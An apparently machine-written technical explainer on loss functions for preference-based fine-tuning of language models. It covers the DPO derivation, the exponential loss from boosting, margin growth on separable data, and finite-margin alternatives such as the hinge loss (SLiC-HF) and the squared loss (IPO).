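# Alternatives to exponential loss in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

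## How a language model is tuned on pairs of responses

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on prompts that each come with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training shifts the model's probability from the worse response towards the better one. A loss function measures how poorly the model currently separates the two responses, and training reduces this loss. The function's shape determines how strongly each pair counts. The usual choice is the logistic loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. For pairs that the model already separates well, this loss behaves almost exactly like the exponential loss of the older classification algorithm AdaBoost. Several groups have proposed replacing the logistic loss with losses of a different shape.

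### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, points out the drawback that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

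In supervised instruction tuning, people or a stronger model write good responses to a collection of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses, token by token. The method needs a good response for every prompt, and the data contain no examples of what to avoid. Comparisons provide such examples and often cost less to collect, since it is easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write an expert one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives this ease as a reason for using comparisons.

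A preference pair is a prompt x with a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser). In the classic setup, the instruction-tuned model writes both responses and a human rater chooses between them. Today a strong model usually chooses, and sometimes the winner is assigned without comparing the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs used for the open model Olmo 3, each with one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model's response counts as the winner by default, which must be wrong for some pairs.

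### The reward-model route

The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adds two steps after supervised tuning. Lambert and Timbers trace the standard three-step form to OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 (*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026).

Developers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score r(y). The data hold choices and no scores, so the fit needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

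P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

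Real preferences do not always fit this assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to raters who disagree with one another and to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce a cycle.

The next step trains the language model to produce responses that score well, without letting it wander too far. Write π(y) for the probability that the model under training gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. The objective to maximise is

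average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of parting. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it has already scored, and because without it the model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

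Text generation involves discrete choices, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They instead use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the model. The procedure keeps several large networks in memory and generates text throughout training, and it has a reputation for instability.

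### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, in theory reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or any sampling. In the June 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observed that DPO had begun to disappear from the leading recipes once large-scale reinforcement learning took over in 2025. Some open models still use it, including *Olmo 3* (2025), which applies it before reinforcement learning, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which applies it after. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the model trains on its own current responses.

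The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective. Fix one prompt, and build a new distribution q by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

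The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and q are identical. The best model is therefore q, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The smaller β is, the stronger the rescaling.

This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of length 200 alone. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

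r(y) = β · log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the troublesome term cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β · log(q(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − β · log(q(y_l)/π₀(y_l)) ).

The trainable model π then replaces the unknown optimum q, and ordinary model fitting finds the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability above. The quantity β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) takes the place of the reward model's score, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

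### The margin, and one pair worked through

A few names make the loss easier to handle. The log-ratio difference ρ measures how much more the tuned model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model:

ρ = [log π(y_w) − log π₀(y_w)] − [log π(y_l) − log π₀(y_l)].

The DPO loss is the logistic loss f(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), averaged over all pairs, where m = βρ is the margin. Computing it requires four numbers per pair, each the sum of a response's token log-probabilities. Two of them come from the frozen reference model. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* advises computing those two once in advance, which halves peak memory.

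Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45 (the figures are invented). The tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. After some training, the tuned model gives the two responses −58 and −52. The preferred response's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 7, so ρ = 2 − (−7) = 9. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 0.9 and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 0.34.

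The tuned model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability, by a factor of exp(6), or about 400. A positive margin means only that tuning has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

How hard the pair goes on pushing depends on the slope of the loss curve. Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters gives

−β · w(m) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)],

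where w(m), the gradient weight, is minus the slope of f at m. A step of training moves against this gradient, so it raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to β times the weight. For the logistic loss the weight is σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.29 at the margin of 0.9. The table adds two variations on the example.

| Situation | β | ρ | Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight |
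|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| The worked pair | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.289 |
| The same pair with a larger β | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| A pair that has moved the wrong way | 0.1 | −9 | −0.9 | 1.241 | 0.711 |

Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly get more weight, and pairs that it ranks correctly get less. Rafailov and colleagues thought this weighting was important because the model could degenerate when they removed it and gave every pair the same weight throughout training.

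The table also shows how β restrains the model. Because the gradient carries a factor of β, it starts out larger when β is larger, at 0.25 per unit of ρ for β = 0.5 against 0.05 for β = 0.1. But it also shrinks much sooner, and by ρ = 9 it has dropped to about 0.005 for β = 0.5 and only to 0.029 for β = 0.1.

β also affects how far the model should move. If raters would choose y_w nine times in ten, the margin under the Bradley–Terry model should be log 9, about 2.2. The model reaches that margin at ρ = 4.4 when β is 0.5 and at ρ = 22 when β is 0.1, the default in the original code. The odds between the two responses shift by a factor of 81 in the first case and 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, in the second. Even the second shift is small per token. If each response is 200 tokens long and the two share the change equally, the log-probability of each token changes by an average of 0.055.

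Values of β from different recipes are comparable only when the log-probabilities are on the same scale. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, uses β = 5 but averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. For responses of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to β = 0.025 with summed log-probabilities, which is far less strict than β = 5 would be on that scale.

### Replacing the logistic curve

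The margin can be used with losses other than the logistic loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this point by treating reward modelling as binary classification, the task of assigning one of two labels to an example. Each example is a pair of responses (y₁, y₂), labelled +1 if raters prefer the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The classifier's prediction is the reward difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). It is correct when it has the same sign as the label, which means that the product of the two is positive. This product equals the margin, r(y_w) − r(y_l), regardless of the order of the responses.

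The number of mistakes would be the natural quantity to minimise, but gradient descent needs a slope, and the mistake count is a step function of the product, flat everywhere except at zero. Classification researchers have spent decades studying sloping substitutes for the step, including the logistic loss and the exponential loss.

Tang and colleagues take any such substitute f, write the reward-fitting loss f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), and replace the reward difference with the margin m = βρ. Averaging f(m) over the pairs gives a loss on the language model itself. Besides DPO, this form covers IPO, which uses the squared loss (m − 1)², and the main term of SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m).

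Tang and colleagues require only that f slope downwards at m = 0. Every pair has margin zero when training begins, so a flat curve there would not move the model, and a rising one would push it towards the rejected response. At the first step, any given loss weights all pairs equally, so all admissible losses move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. Their directions diverge once the margins spread out and the curves assign different weights to different pairs.

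DPO was attractive because it solves the same problem as RLHF, and Tang and colleagues prove that this remains true when a different curve f is used. If a model π globally minimises the average of f(m), then π is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the same β and reference model, for a reward function that globally minimises the average of f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

The proof repeats the DPO derivation. Any reward function has an optimal model q, and the reward equals β · log(q(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the reward and its optimal model always have the same loss. Searching for the best reward is therefore equivalent to searching for the best model. The proof doesn't use the logistic function or the Bradley–Terry model, which is needed only to interpret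 the logistic loss as a likelihood.

Two losses can both be "equivalent to RLHF" under the theorem and still lead to different models, because each curve f has its own fitted reward. The argument also requires a reference model that gives every response some positive probability and a trainable model flexible enough to represent q. Language models meet the first condition in principle, since their output probabilities are never exactly zero.

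Reaching the global minimum is the harder condition to meet. Training runs stop after a limited number of gradient steps; the run in *Limite 1B* made 140 updates, each on 128 pairs. Tang and colleagues themselves warn that arguments of this kind rely heavily on global minimisation, and Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum.

Some losses have no minimum on some data sets. For example, with a single preference pair, the logistic and exponential losses both keep falling towards zero as the margin grows, but neither reaches it at any finite margin. There is then no minimiser for the theorem to apply to, and the resulting model depends on how training proceeds and when it ends.

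## The exponential loss and what an exponential tail does

The exponential loss is f(m) = exp(−m). The negative of its slope is also exp(−m), so a pair's gradient weight equals its loss. The function comes from boosting, a family of classification methods from the 1990s, and researchers used it to learn rankings long before anyone applied it to language models.

### From AdaBoost to preference pairs

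Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, each perhaps only slightly better than a coin flip. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, every training example starts with the same weight. In each round, the algorithm fits a weak classifier to the weighted examples and computes its error e, the share of the total weight on examples it gets wrong. The classifier's vote in the final decision is multiplied by log((1 − e)/e). The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by (1 − e)/e and rescales all the weights to sum to one.

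If e is 30%, the factor is 7/3, and after rescaling the misclassified examples hold half of the total weight. If ten such classifiers in a row get an example wrong, its weight grows by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, relative to an example that all ten get right.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, explained this procedure as the stepwise minimisation of a loss. Let y be an example's label, +1 or −1, and let F be half the weighted sum of the votes. AdaBoost reduces the average of exp(−yF) by adding one classifier at a time, and it weights each example by exp(−yF), up to rescaling. Here yF is the classifier's counterpart of the margin m.

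Friedman and colleagues also showed that the exponential loss estimates half the log-odds of the label. If the label is +1 with probability p, the average loss is p · exp(−F) + (1 − p) · exp(F), which is smallest at F = ½ log(p/(1 − p)). The logistic loss is smallest at log(p/(1 − p)), twice that value. For a preference pair that nine raters in ten would decide the same way, the best margin is therefore 1.1 under the exponential loss and 2.2 under the logistic loss. When raters disagree and the model can fit their preferences exactly, the exponential loss with a given β has the same optimum as the logistic loss with twice that β.

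*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) extended boosting to preference pairs with RankBoost, an algorithm based on AdaBoost. In one example, Alice has ranked the films she has seen, and RankBoost combines other viewers' rankings into a score H that reproduces her order and extends it to films she has not seen. The training data are pairs of items, each weighted by how much its order matters. The pairs may contradict one another, since the method does not assume that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

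RankBoost is designed to misorder as few pairs as possible, weighting each pair by its importance. It does this by reducing the weighted average of exp(−(H(x₁) − H(x₀))), where x₁ is the item that should rank higher. Replacing H(y) with β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) gives the exponential loss on the margin m. Tang and colleagues made this replacement in 2024, when they found no existing preference-tuning method that used the exponential loss.

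Rudin and Schapire (2009), in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, studied ranking problems where every item belongs to one of two classes and one class should rank above the other. They proved that AdaBoost and RankBoost eventually do equally well on the training data at both classification and ranking.

### Badly misordered pairs

The exponential and logistic losses treat pairs very differently when the margin is negative and almost identically when it is large and positive.

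| Margin m | Exponential weight, exp(−m) | Logistic weight, σ(−m) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 54.6 | 0.98 | 55.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.02 |

The ratio is exactly 1 + exp(−m). It explodes on the left and tends to 1 on the right.

One complaint about the exponential loss is that a few badly misordered pairs can dominate training. In a batch of 128 pairs where 127 have a margin of 0 and one has a margin of −4, that one pair holds 30% of the total weight under the exponential loss and 1.5% under the logistic loss. If its label is wrong, the exponential loss gives almost a third of that step's weight to a labelling mistake. The logistic loss avoids this problem because no pair's weight can exceed 1. A blend of the two losses doesn't fully avoid it, since the exponential part still dominates at very negative margins.

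Limiting the weight also has a drawback. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared loss curves for classifiers that should score every positive example above every negative one. They criticize the exponential loss for concentrating on the most extreme errors and the logistic loss for a weight that levels off, so that a pair misordered by 10 counts hardly more than one misordered by 4. They prefer a weight that grows in proportion to the error. Their experiments cover image and text classification, where a large error is probably the classifier's mistake. In preference data, a large error may just as well come from a bad label, so their argument for heavier weights applies only partly.

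A separate complaint, about the right side of the table, applies to both losses. The weight is small but positive at m = 4, and even at m = 40. Both losses keep pushing the margin up no matter how large it already is, so replacing one with the other doesn't solve this.

### When one response always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) turned the complaint that the loss never stops pushing into an argument about the optimum of DPO's objective.

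1. Raters always prefer y_w to y_l, so the probability of this preference is 1.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) must then equal 1. The logistic function stays below 1 for every finite number, so the gap between the two rewards must be infinite.
3. The best model for a reward r satisfies q(y_l)/q(y_w) = (π₀(y_l)/π₀(y_w)) · exp(−(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β).
4. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the ratio is zero. The model never produces y_l, however large β is and however probable y_l was under the reference model.

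The KL penalty is still part of the objective, but it is too small to offset an infinite reward. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, moving all the probability to one of them produces a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69, so the penalty is only 0.69β.

The penalty gradually loses its effect as preferences approach unanimity. The reward gap is 2.2 when 90% of raters agree, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. An increase in agreement from 90% to 98.8% adds as much reward as an increase from 50% to 90%, although it reflects a far smaller change in what people want. The exponential loss halves the fitted gap at every level of agreement, but the gap still grows to infinity as agreement approaches 100%, so the penalty still loses its effect.

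Azar and colleagues illustrated the argument with three responses, a, b and c, and three recorded preferences, a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained a small model on these pairs for 18,000 steps with Adam. DPO moved essentially all the probability to a at every value of β they tried. They proposed a squared loss instead, which has its minimum at a finite margin.

Tang and colleagues object that preferences over responses are almost never unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer y_w, the best margin under the logistic loss is log 4, or about 1.4, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. They also report that losses favoring a larger margin on each comparison, however large it already is, behaved reasonably well in their experiments.

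Training uses the recorded preferences, and a pair usually has only one label. Azar and colleagues point out that a true rate of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. A sample of one label is always unanimous. At that rate, three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time. The rejected response also usually appears in no other pair, so nothing in the data favours it.

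This reply is strongest for a model that can treat each pair separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs. Suppose raters choose the blunter answer in some pairs and the gentler one in other, similar pairs. The updates to the parameters that control bluntness then largely cancel, and the model can learn roughly the true split without seeing two labels for any one pair. It can still memorise individual pairs, and this becomes more likely the more often it trains on them.

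Another objection is that nobody trains to the optimum. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits the damage. For a rough idea of how much, suppose gradient descent could act directly on ρ, in very small steps, under the exponential loss. After a training time t (the number of steps times their size), the margin would be log(1 + β²t), and ρ would be the margin divided by β.

| Training time t | ρ with β = 0.1 | ρ with β = 1 |
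|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 92 | 13.8 |

At both times the larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, but neither value limits how far the model can move. That distance depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training together, whereas under the derivation of DPO it should depend on β alone.

RLHF with a separate reward model makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, but Azar and colleagues expect it to overfit less. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits unanimous pairs and gives them a finite reward gap. When the gap is finite, the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

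### Gradient descent on separable data

A unanimous pair is the simplest case of separable data, where some setting of the parameters gives every example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes on such data when the model is linear. In a linear model, each margin is the inner product w · x of a weight vector w with the example's feature vector x, after flipping the sign of x for negative examples. Once w separates the data, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so the length of w grows without bound.

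Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of w nevertheless converges to the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector for which the smallest margin in the data set is as large as possible. This happens even though the loss has no explicit term for maximizing the smallest margin. The result holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size.

The exponential tail causes this. When two examples have margins of 2 and 4, the one with the smaller margin has 7.4 times the weight of the other. Once w has grown enough to make the margins 5 and 10, the ratio is 148. As w keeps growing, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient, and w turns toward a weighted sum of those examples alone. They are the support vectors of the classical support vector machine, which looks for the maximum-margin direction explicitly.

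The logistic loss has the same limit, because its weights approach exp(−m) as the margins grow. On data that no parameter setting can separate, some margins stay negative, and the two losses can lead to quite different solutions.

The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but the error in direction typically falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

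The slow phase can still change a model considerably. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, for up to 4,000 passes over the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the average loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the weights kept growing, which made the classifier more confident in its remaining wrong predictions. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to ignore a rising held-out loss and use the held-out error rate to decide whether to stop training.

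That advice doesn't transfer well to preference tuning. Doubling the length of w changes none of a classifier's decisions, because they depend only on the sign of its score. But a language model samples from its probabilities, which depend on the size of the margin. With β = 0.1, increasing the margin from 2 to 4 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(20), about 500 million, even though the pair was already in the right order. As the margin keeps growing, the language model moves further from its reference model.

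### Heavier and lighter tails

A loss has a heavier tail than the exponential loss if its gradient weight shrinks more slowly as the margin grows, and a lighter tail if the weight shrinks faster. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines how the tail affects the direction that gradient descent finds and how long it takes to find it.

They found that gradient descent still approaches the maximum-margin direction with other tails if the weight eventually shrinks faster than every power of the margin, provided that the curve is well behaved and the direction converges at all. With a polynomial tail, such as a weight of 1/m² at margin m, it generally approaches a different direction. An example with twice the margin of another then has a quarter of its weight, however large the margins become. Examples with larger margins therefore keep a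 fixed share of the influence, and those with the smallest margins never come to dominate.

With a fixed step size, the exponential tail also converges fastest in this family. The lighter tail exp(−m²) worsens the guaranteed rate from 1/log t to 1/√(log t), and tails somewhat heavier than exponential do not improve on 1/log t either. Nacson and colleagues obtained a much faster rate, log t/√t, by keeping the exponential loss and dividing each step by the size of the gradient, which compensates for the vanishing weights.

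Fast convergence to this direction is desirable for a classifier, but in preference tuning the growth of the margin may matter more. If gradient descent acts directly on a single margin with β = 1, the margin reaches about 14 by time 1,000,000 under the exponential loss, about 4 with a weight of exp(−m²), and about 140 with a weight of 1/m². A polynomial tail should therefore make the problem of unbounded margin growth considerably worse.

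No preference-tuning experiment in these studies tests that expectation. Of the six losses that Tang and colleagues list, three have weights that shrink exponentially, and the other three have weights that reach zero or change sign. Azar and colleagues compare their squared loss only with DPO.

The effect of the shrinking gradient depends on the optimiser. Tang and colleagues describe the shrinking gradient of the logistic and exponential losses as a form of regularisation, since the model moves less and less as the margins grow. This is right for plain gradient descent, but Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam's steps shrink much less than the gradients do, so much of the regularisation is lost. Adam can also converge to a different solution. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues,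 it separated the data but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

### DPO in a linearised network

A language model is not linear in its parameters, so none of these theorems applies to DPO as it stands. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, bridged the gap with an approximation. They assume that the parameters move so little that each margin changes linearly with them:

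m ≈ Φ · Δθ, where Φ = β · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and Φ is the pair's gradient vector, computed once at the start. DPO then becomes ordinary logistic regression with one feature vector Φ per pair, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies. If the pairs are separable, the direction of Δθ converges to the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the support pairs. β multiplies every Φ equally, so it does not affect this direction.

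Separability is a plausible assumption for a model with billions of parameters and perhaps a hundred thousand preference pairs. If the vectors Φ are linearly independent, some Δθ gives every pair a positive margin. But if one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the two vectors are exact opposites, and no Δθ can satisfy both. A cycle of preferences among three responses to the same prompt also rules out separation.

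Sasaki and Sato also show that the number of support pairs cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the vectors Φ, divided by the square of the maximum margin. For two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on 100 pairs, the bound was 14 and 11 pairs. At least 86 of the 100 pairs would therefore not affect the final direction in the linearised model.

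One experiment tested whether real training behaves similarly by adding up the gradient weight of each of 1,000 pairs over the whole run and measuring the share of the total held by the top 100. If the weight were spread evenly, those 100 pairs would hold 10%.

| Model | After the first pass | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 39.6% (1,000 passes) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 43.7% (1,000 passes) |
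| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 52.5% (3 passes) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 43.8% (3 passes) |

The larger models reached this concentration within three passes, so it can arise in a run of realistic length. The concentration is weaker evidence that the models were approaching the maximum-margin direction, because any loss that gives pairs less weight as their margin grows will shift influence towards the pairs the model learns last, whether or not the direction of the update is converging. Even a linear model also approaches the theorem's limit only logarithmically, and Sasaki and Sato caution that the linear approximation may fail as a large model trains.

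## Losses that aim at a finite margin: hinge, squared and truncated quadratic

A finite-margin loss stops pushing a pair's margin up once the margin reaches a set value, and some also push it back down when it exceeds that value. For the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses, the value is m = 1. Since m = βρ, a pair reaches it at ρ = 1/β, or ρ = 10 when β = 0.1.

| Loss | f(m) | Gradient weight | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
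|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2 · max(0, 1 − m) | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The logistic loss still has a weight of 0.018 at m = 4. The hinge and the truncated quadratic have zero weight there, and the squared loss has a negative weight, so it reduces the margin between the two responses.

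### The hinge loss and SLiC-HF

The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, link its use on preference pairs to RankSVM, a ranking method from 2002. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used it to tune a language model on human comparisons of summaries. Their loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ · log π(y_ref).

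The first term is a hinge with its threshold at δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on another response, y_ref, weighted by λ. It keeps the model close to where it started, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The hinge alone could not do this, because it depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so both could fall a long way without increasing it. For y_ref, they tried the human-written summary and the best of the model's own samples, and found little difference.

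This loss needs no reference model, which saves memory but also changes which pairs contribute to training. The hinge in the table, which Liu and colleagues call SLiC-norm, uses m = βρ and has no supervised term. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45. The original hinge reaches zero only when the preferred response leads by 1, a relative shift of 16. SLiC-norm with β = 0.1 reaches zero after a shift of 10, when the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the original hinge would be zero from the start and provide no gradient, while SLiC-norm would still widen the gap by 10.

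Any finite-margin loss on m can therefore reach zero on a pair that the model still orders wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens with the squared loss whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/β in log-probability.

In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho describes the reference model's log-ratio as a threshold that differs from pair to pair. Cho's hinge version of DPO is max(0, −m), which omits the constant 1 that gets training started in the usual hinge. Every margin starts at 0, so without the constant the loss is already zero on every pair and training hardly changes the model.

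Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 770 million parameters. In the direct version, they trained it on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by other models. In the sampling version, they sampled eight summaries per post from the model and chose training pairs using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model fitted to the human comparisons. They used the same ranking model to compare each system's summaries with human-written ones.

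| Training | Win rate against human-written summaries | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| More supervised tuning, on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sampling | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The ranking model had chosen the training pairs for the sampling version, so its evaluation of that version is partly circular. But human raters also favored SLiC-HF. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time. They also preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons, although SLiC-HF's summaries were somewhat longer and the two systems did about equally well at matched lengths.

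These are good results for the recipe, but they are weak evidence about the hinge, because no run replaced it with a logistic loss. The direct version also shows a limit of finite margins. Its loss fell as intended, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off, so Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint. They suspect that the cause was training on other models' summaries. The hinge stops pushing on training pairs once they reach the margin, but this doesn't directly limit what the model writes.

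### Deriving the squared loss

Azar and colleagues posted their squared loss in October 2023, five months after SLiC-HF, and called the method identity preference optimization (IPO). They derived it by changing what the model should maximise. In place of a reward, their objective uses the probability of winning a comparison:

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y comes from the model under training, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ that also produced the training pairs, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds go to infinity as raters approach unanimity, so the KL penalty loses its effect. Azar and colleagues instead set Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1. The loss then follows in five steps.

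1. Let g(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from μ. The objective becomes the average of g(y) minus the KL penalty, so g plays the part of the reward. The best model is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).
2. As with DPO, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves ρ = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ for any two responses.
3. Least squares can fit this condition, by minimising the average of [ρ − (g(y) − g(y′))/τ]² over pairs drawn from μ.
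4. Nobody knows g, but each comparison supplies a result I, equal to 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Azar and colleagues put I in place of g(y) − g(y′). This looks wrong for a single pair, since the average of I is the chance that y beats y′. But ρ is a term for y minus a matching term for y′, so after averaging over all pairs only each response's overall win rate matters. The two losses then differ by a constant.
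5. Every recorded comparison counts twice, as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. The average of (ρ − 1/τ)² and ρ² is (ρ − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant.

The result, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², is the original form of IPO. Setting β = 2τ turns it into (ρ − 1/β)², which equals (m − 1)²/β². It therefore has the same minimum as (m − 1)², and the factor 1/β² only changes the size of the gradient. The factor of two matters when copying settings, because a value of 0.1 sets the target at ρ = 5 if it stands for τ and at ρ = 10 if it stands for β.

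The derivation also gives a reason for the negative weight above m = 1. Since g lies between 0 and 1, no two responses differ in g by more than 1, so at the optimum ρ is at most 1/τ and m is at most 2. A pair at m = 4 is further apart than it could be at the optimum under any preferences.

Both g and the optimum depend on μ. A response has a high g if its usual opponents are weak, even if it would lose to strong ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the IPO solution in terms of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution.

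Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if μ can produce every response that the reference model can. Preference data for a language model never come close to meeting this condition. In an example from their appendix, there are three possible responses but comparisons between only two of them, so the loss fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the probability of the third undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects to IPO because keeping the ratio of two probabilities near its reference value does not keep either probability near its own reference value.

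### The three-response bandit

The IPO paper's only experiments are small problems of this kind, called bandits, in which the model chooses among a few fixed responses without a prompt. The main one is the problem described earlier, in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, and DPO moved to a at every β. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and Azar and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds. IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large.

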